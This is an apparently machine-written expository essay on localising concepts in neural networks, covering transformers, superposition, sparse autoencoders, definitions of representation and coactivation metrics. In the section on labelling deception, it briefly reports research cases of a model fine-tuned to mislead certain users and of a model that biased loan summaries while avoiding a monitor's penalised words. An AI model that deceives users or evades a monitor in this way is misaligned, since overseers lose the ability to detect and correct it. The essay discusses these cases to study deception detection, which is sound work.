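# Localising Concepts in Neural Networks: Definitions, Criteria and the Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Features

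## Networks, components, concepts and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Much of this work matches parts of a network to concepts. Researchers have reported neurons for dog heads, directions for deception and, most famously, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described that feature in 2024. When they raised its value, the model's text shifted to the bridge (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). They found the feature with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the internal values of the first.

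A concept counts as localised when a small, specified set of a network's components meets specified conditions for representing it. Matching a concept to the wrong component can do harm. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) imagine a chest X-ray model whose users trace a pneumonia diagnosis to a neuron they believe detects lung opacity, when it actually responds to markings specific to one hospital.

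### Inference in a transformer

Inference means running a trained network on an input, with its weights fixed, to get an output. Weights are the numbers that training has set; activations are the numbers that the network computes anew for each input. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of an attention module, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$ as

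$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activation vectors after layer $\ell$. They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity. Because every module only adds, $h_\ell$ equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of all modules up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

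The token "bank" starts from the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank". Attention can add information from the word before it, so the two vectors differ in later layers. After the last layer, the network scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's stored vector. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

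### Types of component

A component is any part or description of this computation that one can single out. The usual candidates are these:

- A neuron is one number in the inner layer of an MLP. The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel within an attention module. Its weights determine which positions it draws on and what it adds to the residual stream.
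- A layer is an attention module together with its MLP.
- A direction is a vector $\phi$ in the space of possible activations. Its activation on an input $x$ is the dot product $\phi^\top h(x)$, which measures how far $h(x)$ extends along $\phi$. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer, so a single neuron is a special case.
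- A subspace contains all the sums one can form from multiples of a few directions. Its activation is a vector, with one number for each direction.
- An SAE feature is one unit of an SAE, with its own activation and direction. Researchers dispute whether it is part of the network or only of the SAE.

Neurons are natural candidates because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, which sets the axes of that space apart from other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate all its vectors, undo the rotation in the weights that use them, and leave every output unchanged. A single coordinate is therefore no more likely to represent a concept than any other direction in the stream.

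To compare components with concepts, Yan and colleagues treat a component as a function $f$ that takes an input and returns an activation. Neurons, directions, SAE features and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) all fit this description. Some components return many activations for one input, such as one for each region of an image, and researchers then usually take the average or the maximum.

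### What counts as a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets this dispute aside and starts from the roles that concepts play, one of which is to apply to some objects and not to others. An extensional definition of a concept lists the objects it applies to, as when someone defines "metro" by pointing to every metro system. An intensional definition gives the properties that an object must have, as when someone defines a tree as something that has a stem, grows roots and consists of wood.

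Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) combine the two in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They begin with a collection of objects and a collection of sentences that may be true of them. For example, the sentence "it is red" is true of a certain set of objects. If it is the only sentence in the collection that is true of every object in that set, the sentence and the set together form a concept.

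A concept therefore depends on the collection. If every red object in it is round and every round object is red, the procedure returns both sentences, and nothing in the collection distinguishes red from round. Similarly, if opaque lungs and the hospital's markings always occur together in a set of images, we cannot tell by counting activations which of the two the X-ray neuron responds to.

When membership is also uncertain, Barbiero and colleagues replace the set with a function that gives the probability that an object has the concept. A doubtful shade of red might get 0.9. Yan and colleagues likewise define a concept as a function $c(x)$ with values between 0 and 1. Human annotators supply only zeros and ones, so the function then amounts to a set. A model that compares images with text can supply the values in between.

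Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, for any distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Networks may well use concepts that people lack. But people can't label inputs for a concept they can't describe, so tests that rely on labels cover only the concepts people can name.

Concrete concepts are easy to label. A few lines of code can decide whether a text contains the word "bank". A reader has to look at the rest of the sentence to decide whether "bank" means a financial institution, but two readers will seldom disagree. Deception is much harder to label. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A false statement alone does not establish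 this, so whoever labels it must also make a claim about the system's beliefs and goals.

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably belongs at the same level as the opossum.

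Another of their cases is less clear. Training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Either a plan to conceal something or a reflex could produce those summaries, and an experimenter has to change the situation and see how the behaviour changes to tell which it is. For "deception", then, $c(x)$ may have no agreed value on the inputs that matter most, and no measured match between a component and the concept can be more certain than the labels.

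### Local and distributed representation

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart were already discussing in 1986 whether a concept should have its own unit. In a local representation, each entity is represented by one computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in many patterns.

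Local representations are easier to understand, but distributed ones generalise without extra machinery. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, the weight changes made in learning that chimpanzees like onions also alter what the network predicts about gorillas. When items are unrelated, the same overlap causes harmful interference. Orthogonal patterns would prevent this interference, but they would also prevent the generalisation. Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, from the same year, turned to networks that learn suitable patterns in training. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenter had chosen the patterns.

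The contrast also depends on scale. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So a researcher may trace a concept to one layer and still find no single neuron that represents it.

Some neurons in trained networks respond to unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they optimised images to excite this neuron, the images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle property in common. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which makes the network hard to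 understand one neuron at a time. Researchers still disagree about how polysemantic a typical neuron is.

### Directions and superposition

A concept with no neuron of its own may still have a direction of its own. The linear representation hypothesis, in the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it, holds that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation vector is

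$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$$

A direction involving a thousand neurons is both a distributed pattern over those neurons and a single component.

The hypothesis has several versions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single exception would refute the strong version, but the weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could count against it. They also describe how Park and colleagues (2024) compare pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Researchers using this approach can ask whether the differences between paired vectors share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it.

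*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes a weaker property, linear separability, which requires only that a flat boundary divide the inputs with a concept from those without it. Separability does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. Additivity is stricter and requires the vector for a composite to equal the sum of the vectors for its parts. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's vector for an elephant to its vector for a pink ball, and the sum was close to the vector for a picture of both.

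A probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is stated. Lee and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. The probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, and 99% when classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone".

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than $d$ concepts by using directions that overlap. For example, a network with two dimensions could store three concepts (bridges, chess and Arabic script) by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The readout for a concept is the dot product of its direction with the activation vector.

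| Concepts present | Activation vector | Readout: bridges | Readout: chess | Readout: Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Bridges and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one concept present, a ReLU sets the two negative readouts to zero and leaves the right answer. With two present, their readouts are each 0.5 instead of 1, and with three the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The scheme works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, only about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. Neither coordinate represents a single concept, because the first changes with all three and the second with both chess and Arabic.

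Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements. Their networks compressed a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and reconstructed it as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. The loss weighted the squared error on each feature by its importance. When five features were often active and the network had two dimensions, it stored only the two most important features, at right angles. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles, which networks without the ReLU never did.

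Barez and colleagues point out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the directions from the vectors. An SAE attempts this for one place in the network, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, which holds one activation for each SAE feature. Training drives most entries of $z$ to zero on any given input. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, to give an approximation $\hat h$ of the original:

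$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions, and together they make up the dictionary. For the middle layers of a language model, Barez and colleagues give four to eight times as many features as dimensions as the standard size. Training minimises the average, over many activation vectors, of

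$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $z$. Counting the non-zero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, could not minimise it. Designers usually also fix the length of each dictionary direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions, without making $z$ sparser.

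Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions for bridges, chess and Arabic script, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has biases of zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. Let $h = (2, 0.1)$, which represents bridges strongly, with a little noise. The dot products with the three directions are 2, −0.91 and −1.09. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2 \times (1, 0) = (2, 0)$. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.2, so the loss is 0.21.

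If the encoder had given 1.95 instead of 2, the error would have risen to 0.0125 and the penalty would have fallen to 0.195, for a lower loss of 0.2075. The penalty therefore favours activations that are slightly too small, an effect called shrinkage. Several SAE variants are designed to avoid it. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every output that exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Gated SAEs use one set of weights to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. Batch top-k SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others.

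The loss does not refer to concepts, so training yields many unnamed features, which researchers name afterwards. They usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is highly active and some on which it is not, and ask what the highly active texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a feature interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. They suggest checking a proposed name by having a language model label whether each text contains the concept, then measuring how well the labels agree with the feature's activations.

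## Definitions of a localised concept

### Localisation in the life sciences

Biologists explain what an organism can do by finding out which of its parts do what. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe two steps in this process, drawing on the philosophers of science Bechtel, Richardson and Craver. Decomposition breaks a phenomenon down into smaller functions, often over several rounds. Localisation assigns one of these functions to the part of the system hypothesised to carry it out. For instance, an account of blood circulation separates pumping the blood from keeping it flowing in one direction, and assigns the first function to the heart muscle and the second to the valves. Researchers can check such an account by recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from what they have learned about its parts.

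Kästner and Crook argue that large networks need the same treatment, because training gives their parts roles that no programmer chose. Their main case is Olah and colleagues' study of the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that strongly excited the neurons in its first five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. They sorted the neurons into families and found one that seemed to detect curves. Then they traced its connections back towards the input. Filters for edges fed neurons for short line segments, which fed neurons for lines and rough curves, which fed the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

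These neurons might have been detecting a few curved objects instead of curves in general. The team therefore tested them on artificial curves and found that neither fill nor colour affected the response. One of the researchers also set a network's weights by hand to follow the same plan, and that network's responses closely resembled InceptionV1's.

The architecture does not mark this circuit out as a unit, so Kästner and Crook let any structure count as a component if it serves a function. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to match functional roles. It also rejects the usual contrast between studying a network's mechanisms and studying its behaviour. A part belongs to a mechanism only in relation to something the mechanism does, so a claim of localisation has to name a behaviour as well as a part. *Enhancing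 AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) holds that the more extensively a system supports localisation, the more mechanistically interpretable it is.

A curve detector's function is easy to state because it only has to detect curves. For concepts such as addition or deception, researchers must first define what a component has to do to represent them.

### Coactivation and functional role

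Freiesleben derives an answer from two roles that concepts play. They pick out the objects they apply to, and they enable whoever has learned them to perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve moderately difficult problems she has never seen. Learning comes in degrees, and she may add positive numbers correctly but fail with negative ones.

The definition has one condition for each role. A component $U$ of a model represents a learned concept $C$ if it meets both:

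1. Coactivation: $U$ is active when the model receives instances of $C$.
2. Functional role: removing or manipulating $U$ removes or changes the part that $C$ plays in the model's prediction.

A component represents addition, for example, if it is active every time the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it. Freiesleben means representation in the sense used for scientific models, which implies nothing about minds. In Newton's law of gravity, the variable $m$ represents mass because a larger $m$ leads to a larger predicted pull. Representation is rarely perfect, so a component may meet either condition to a greater or lesser degree.

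Much of the evidence for concept neurons concerns only coactivation. Bau and colleagues (2017) matched units in image classifiers to concepts by comparing the region of an image that activated a unit with the region that people had labelled. They divided the regions' overlap by their combined area, and counted a unit as a detector if the result exceeded 0.04. As Freiesleben notes, even their best examples reached only about 0.3, and in one network up to 37 units matched "airplane". Units that matched a concept also often contributed little to recognising it. When Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

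Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt the two conditions as a working hypothesis for SAE features and test it on the language model Llama 3.1. They require that a feature respond reliably to a concept in the input, and that changing the feature change the corresponding concept in the output. This suits text generation, where strengthening a bridge feature should produce more text about bridges. Freiesleben's broader wording also covers cases such as a wheel detector in a vehicle classifier, which may raise the probability of "car" although no wheel appears in the output.

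### An always-active component

Taken literally, the two conditions allow components that nobody would call representations of addition. Suppose 1% of a language model's inputs require addition, and some component is active on every input, including those. If the model produces gibberish without that component, removing it also stops the model from adding. Both the component and the network as a whole then meet the two conditions.

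One remedy is to require that the component be inactive when the concept is absent (high precision as well as high recall, in the terms researchers use). Another is to require that its activation carry information about the concept. The standard measure is mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h),$$

where $Z$ records whether the input requires addition and $h$ is the activation. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ before one knows the activation, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 1% of inputs require addition, $H(Z)$ is about 0.08 bits. A constant activation leaves all of this uncertainty in place, so its mutual information is zero. A component that is active on additions and on nothing else removes all of it, and scores 0.08.

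The two remedies admit different components. A component that is active on every input except additions also scores 0.08 bits, but it fails the coactivation condition completely. A component that is always active, but more strongly during addition, also carries information. Whether it coactivates with addition depends on the threshold for counting it as active.

Neither remedy excludes a component as large as the whole network, since the full set of activations carries information about nearly everything the network processes. To exclude it, a definition must limit the component's size and require causal specificity, which means that changing the component affects the intended concept and little else. For example, researchers may ablate a component by replacing its activation with zero or another reference value. If this ruins the model's grammar as well as its addition, they learn little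 about addition.

### A component with a backup

The opposite problem arises when the conditions exclude a component that performs the computation. Suppose component A computes sums, and component B does the same whenever A is inactive. Researchers have found such backups among the attention heads of language models. The table shows how such a network would answer 3 + 4 under different interventions.

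| Intervention | Value from A | Value from B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Silent | 7 |
| Remove A | None | 7 | 7 |
| Remove B | 7 | None | 7 |
| Remove A and B | None | None | No sum |
| Remove A, keep B silent | None | Silent | No sum |
| Set A to 8 | 8 | Silent | 8 |

Removing A alone changes nothing, so a researcher who only removes single components would conclude that A plays no role in the addition. A still meets Freiesleben's condition, which also counts manipulation, because setting A to 8 changes the answer. A researcher who prefers removal can silence B while removing A, or treat A and B as one component.

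The right choice depends on the purpose. A is the answer if the aim is to learn how the network normally adds, but removing the ability requires finding both. The same caution applies to the airplane units. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would do little harm, because removing units has generally had small effects. But when units back one another up, the network can do without any one of them and still need the group.

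### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds on the philosophy of cognitive science. In Harding's setting, a system performs a task $D$, which is a set of inputs with a measure of how good each output is. The earlier part of the system turns an input $s$ into an activation vector $h(s)$, and the later part turns this vector into an output. What represents a property, such as a word's part of speech, is the whole pattern of vectors $h(D)$ that the task's inputs produce. A single vector is informative only as one of many, much as a single message is informative only to someone who knows the code. The pattern represents a property $Z$ if it meets three conditions:

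1. Information: the pattern carries information about $Z$.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for a vector to misrepresent $Z$ for some input.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding's information criterion corresponds roughly to Freiesleben's coactivation, but excludes constant activations from the start. Use corresponds to functional role, and Harding's test for it includes causal specificity, since the experimenter must reduce the information about $Z$ without changing the information about other properties. Misrepresentation has no counterpart in Freiesleben's definition.

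It is included because people use representations to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some component represents parts of speech and can represent them incorrectly. To test it, the researcher shifts the activation vector so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, changing as little else as possible, and checks whether the model now gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

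A component can be wrong about parts of speech only if it represents them, which requires carrying information about them. When a component misrepresents a noun as a verb, it carries this information across the task, but on this input it leads the later layers to treat the noun as a verb.

### The disjunction problem

We cannot tell from information alone whether a response is an error or a correct response to something else. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue for interpretability researchers, explains this with an old philosophical example in which a component that responds to horses also responds to a cow seen at night. The component may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse, or cow at night" and be right every time. Its activations are the same either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it also applies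 to the X-ray neuron that may detect lung opacity or one hospital's markings.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) attributes a related difficulty to the use of examples, which define a concept only extensionally. They do not specify how it relates to other concepts, such as the fact that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane.

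The dialogue considers a solution based on biological function. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in our ancestors, so pumping is their function and the thumping noise is a by-product. A heart that stops has failed at its function, but it is still a heart. Similarly, if training shaped a component to detect horses, its response to a cow is a malfunction.

Readers of *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* raised several objections. Training may never have included a cow at night, so it may have done nothing to favour "horse" over "horse, or cow at night". Training also acts on the whole network, and later layers may correct an imperfect detector's mistakes. Finally, an SAE feature for cats might respond to raccoons only because of how the SAE was trained, in which case the error would be in the measurement, and the network itself does not confuse the two animals.

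One reader proposed instead that the response to the cow is an error if it leads the observer to expect a horse when someone shines a torch on the animal. This is close to Harding's own view that a vector is incorrect if the later part of the system treats the input as having a property it lacks. I find this standard more useful for work on trained networks because a researcher can test it without reconstructing what training selected for. It also distinguishes a fallible detector from a polysemantic one. For the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars, the response to a car would be an error only if later layers treated the car as a cat.

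### Representation without a misrepresentation condition

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a definition without the misrepresentation condition. Its purpose is to distinguish networks that represent things from networks that merely look up stored answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. For Yetman, an internal state $R$ of a system represents $z$, which can be a property, an object or anything else, if four conditions hold:

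- Information: $R$ carries information about $z$, so that their mutual information is above zero.
- Exploitability: the system can make its behaviour towards $z$ depend on that information. A map of Toronto would fail this condition if its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk.
- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to $z$, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
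- Role: $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour. The map also carries information about the ink at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does has to do with ink.

The four conditions are jointly sufficient, and Yetman leaves open whether they are necessary. In the addition example, the robustness condition rules out memorisation. A component that stored a long list of memorised sums would be active whenever the network added, and the network would fail without it. The memorisation would show only on sums missing from the training data.

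Yetman gives two main arguments against requiring that a representation be able to misrepresent. Both target the idea that accuracy explains success and inaccuracy explains failure. A driver who has an accurate map but reads it with the compass directions reversed will reliably get lost. Another driver, whose map is wrong about everything except the highways, will do perfectly well by staying on them. Since success depends on how the system uses a representation, Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Yetman adds in a footnote that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

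These examples show that errors and failures do not always occur together, but Harding already says that misrepresentation typically, though not always, worsens performance. The highway map counts as inaccurate only because it is a map of Toronto, so the example relies on the possibility of misrepresentation. The point about knowledge is weaker still, because beliefs are the kind of state that can be false, even though a belief that amounts to knowledge cannot be.

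Harding's condition, however, excludes very few components. It requires only that error be possible in principle, so even a component that never made a mistake in testing could satisfy it. Yetman therefore loses little by dropping it from the list. But researchers still need a standard of error for interpreting their results. Without one, they could turn any false alarm into a success by widening the concept, and a component's response to cows could never count against the claim that it represents horses.

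In practice, a researcher can set the standard for a correct response by defining the concept and labelling the inputs before measuring anything. If a component is claimed to represent horses, its response to a cow then counts against the claim, whatever the cause. To find out whether the response is an error or the component represents something broader than horses, the researcher needs a further experiment on how later layers use the component.

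Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether to tie representation to a particular task. Harding's conditions establish that a pattern represents a property for a particular task. Yetman objects that this gives up too much explanatory power, because owning a map of Toronto explains why someone can get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. That is a good reason to want general claims, but it doesn't make a result from one task general. A component that matters for written sums may have no role in word problems.

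### Representational, causal and editable localisation

The definitions so far specify when a component represents a concept. Research on where language models store facts and skills uses "localised" in three senses, each with its own kind of evidence, and all three also apply to concepts. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can serve as an example.

A concept is representationally localised if a readout can recover information about it from a small set of units. To test this, a researcher trains the readout, such as a linear probe, on those units alone and tests it on new inputs. Success shows that the information is available in those units, but it may also be available in others. To show that it is concentrated in the set, the researcher must use the same type of readout on the remaining units, or on other sets of the same size, and compare the results.

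Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units changes how the model expresses the fact, without making the model worse in other ways. The researcher might remove the units' activations, or replace them with activations from a sentence about another landmark. If the correct answer disappears, that is evidence that the units are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, the researcher can restore their original activations in an otherwise corrupted run and see whether the correct answer returns.

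Editable localisation concerns weights instead of activations. The fact is localised in this sense if updating only a small region of the network can change it, for example by making the model place the tower in Rome. The new answer should also appear when the question is reworded, and unrelated facts should stay the same. Here too, the region should be compared with others, since they might be just as easy to edit.

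Meeting one of these definitions does not establish that a concept meets another. A probe can find information that the network never uses. The layer where an intervention has the largest effect is often not the best one to edit. Some editing methods change the network's answer by storing corrections in a separate memory, leaving the weights that stored the old fact unchanged.

### Targets, units and budgets

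A claim of localisation is therefore incomplete until it specifies four things:

- The target is the concept or fact, together with the inputs that test it. Different wordings of the same fact can lead to different units.
- The units are the kind of component under study, such as neurons, attention heads, directions or SAE features.
- The budget is the number of units that the claim allows, with a rule for counting them.
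- The measuring procedure is the readout, intervention or edit, together with the score that counts as success.

Budgets in different units are not comparable. A direction that involves a thousand neurons counts as one if the unit is a direction, and as a thousand if the unit is a neuron. The number of candidates matters too. Ronge and colleagues report that the largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. A search for the best match among that many features has far more chances to succeed by luck than a search among a few thousand neurons, so any match it finds should be confirmed on fresh inputs.

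Reporting results for several budgets is also more informative than reporting them for one. Suppose a probe for "bridge" reaches 80% accuracy with one neuron, 95% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Whether the concept counts as localised in ten neurons depends on the accuracy required. Without a budget, every concept the network can process counts as localised, because the whole network is an allowed set.

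The claim "the model stores addition in its middle layers" does not specify the inputs tested, the intervention or its measured effect. A complete claim might be that replacing the outputs of three attention heads with their averages lowers accuracy on two-digit sums, written in digits and in words, from 95% to 10%, while accuracy on subtraction stays the same. This would be evidence of causal localisation to three heads. It would not show whether the heads are active only during addition, or whether editing their weights would change how the model adds.

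Many disputes about localisation end once both sides specify these things. One researcher may call a fact localised because editing one layer changes it, while another may call it distributed because probes can read it from twenty layers. Their disagreement is verbal, since they can agree on every measurement. A disagreement is substantive if, even after both sides define their terms, some component would meet one definition and fail the other. The table compares each definition with Freiesleben's on this basis.

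| Definition | What it requires | Difference from Freiesleben's definition | Verbal or substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freiesleben | Activity when the concept is present; a change in the concept's role when the component changes | None | Neither |
| Ronge and colleagues | Reliable activity; a change in the same concept in the output | The effect must appear as the concept itself | Verbal for text about the concept; substantive for a wheel detector in a classifier |
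| Harding | Information; use in a task; possible misrepresentation | Excludes constant activations; admits components that are silent when the concept is present; requires possible error | "Use" and "functional role" differ mostly in wording; the rest is substantive, though possible error excludes little in practice |
| Yetman | Information; exploitability; robust behaviour; causal role | Demands behaviour that survives small changes | Substantive for memorised answers; otherwise largely verbal |
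| Representational localisation | Recovery of the information from a few units | Requires no effect on the output | Substantive |
| Causal localisation | A specific effect from intervening on a few units | Requires no match between activity and the concept | Substantive |
| Editable localisation | A specific, general change from updating a few weights | Concerns where one can change the network, not what its activations represent | Verbal if both sides only mean different things by "localised"; substantive if one infers storage from editing |

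## Measuring whether a component is active when a concept is present

Freiesleben's coactivation condition doesn't specify how often a component must be active when the concept is present, or how rarely it must be active otherwise. Researchers measure both by comparing the component's activations with the concept's labels on the same inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, fitted 19 existing methods into this scheme. The scheme works for any component that returns one number per input.

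### From labelled inputs to scores

The researcher first chooses inputs and labels each one according to whether the concept is present. An input may be a pixel, a token or a whole text. The labels may come from people, from another model, or from the prompt that produced the input. For example, a researcher might prompt an image generator for pictures of cats and label every picture in an ordinary dataset as not containing a cat. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that this leaves some labels missing, because some pictures in the dataset do contain cats.

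The next step is to choose a threshold above which the component counts as active. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE feature, whose activation is exactly zero on most inputs. An ordinary neuron may have a nonzero activation on almost every input, so researchers often count only its highest activations, such as the top 5%. The threshold can limit the score. If a concept occurs in 1% of inputs and the component counts as active on 5%, at most a fifth of the active inputs can contain the concept.

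The researcher then counts four outcomes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens carry the concept, and the component is active on 120 tokens, 80 of which carry the concept.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 80 (true positives, TP) | 40 (false positives, FP) | 120 |
| Inactive | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 9,860 (true negatives, TN) | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

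The most common scores combine these counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of active tokens that carry the concept. Recall is the share of concept tokens on which the component is active. Freiesleben's wording literally requires only recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that are both active and carry the concept, divided by the number that are active, carry the concept, or both. Because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, F1 and IoU rank components in the same order.

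Correlation and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) need no threshold. If $a_i$ is the activation on input $i$, $c_i$ is the label, and bars mark averages, then

$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2}},$$

$$\text{AUROC}=P(a^+>a^-)+\tfrac12 P(a^+=a^-),$$

where $a^+$ is the activation on a random input with the concept and $a^-$ the activation on a random input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The table gives each score for the example, treating the activation as 1 or 0, and for two useless components.

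| Score | Component in the example | Never active | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.67 | Undefined | 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.57 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.73 | Undefined | Undefined |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

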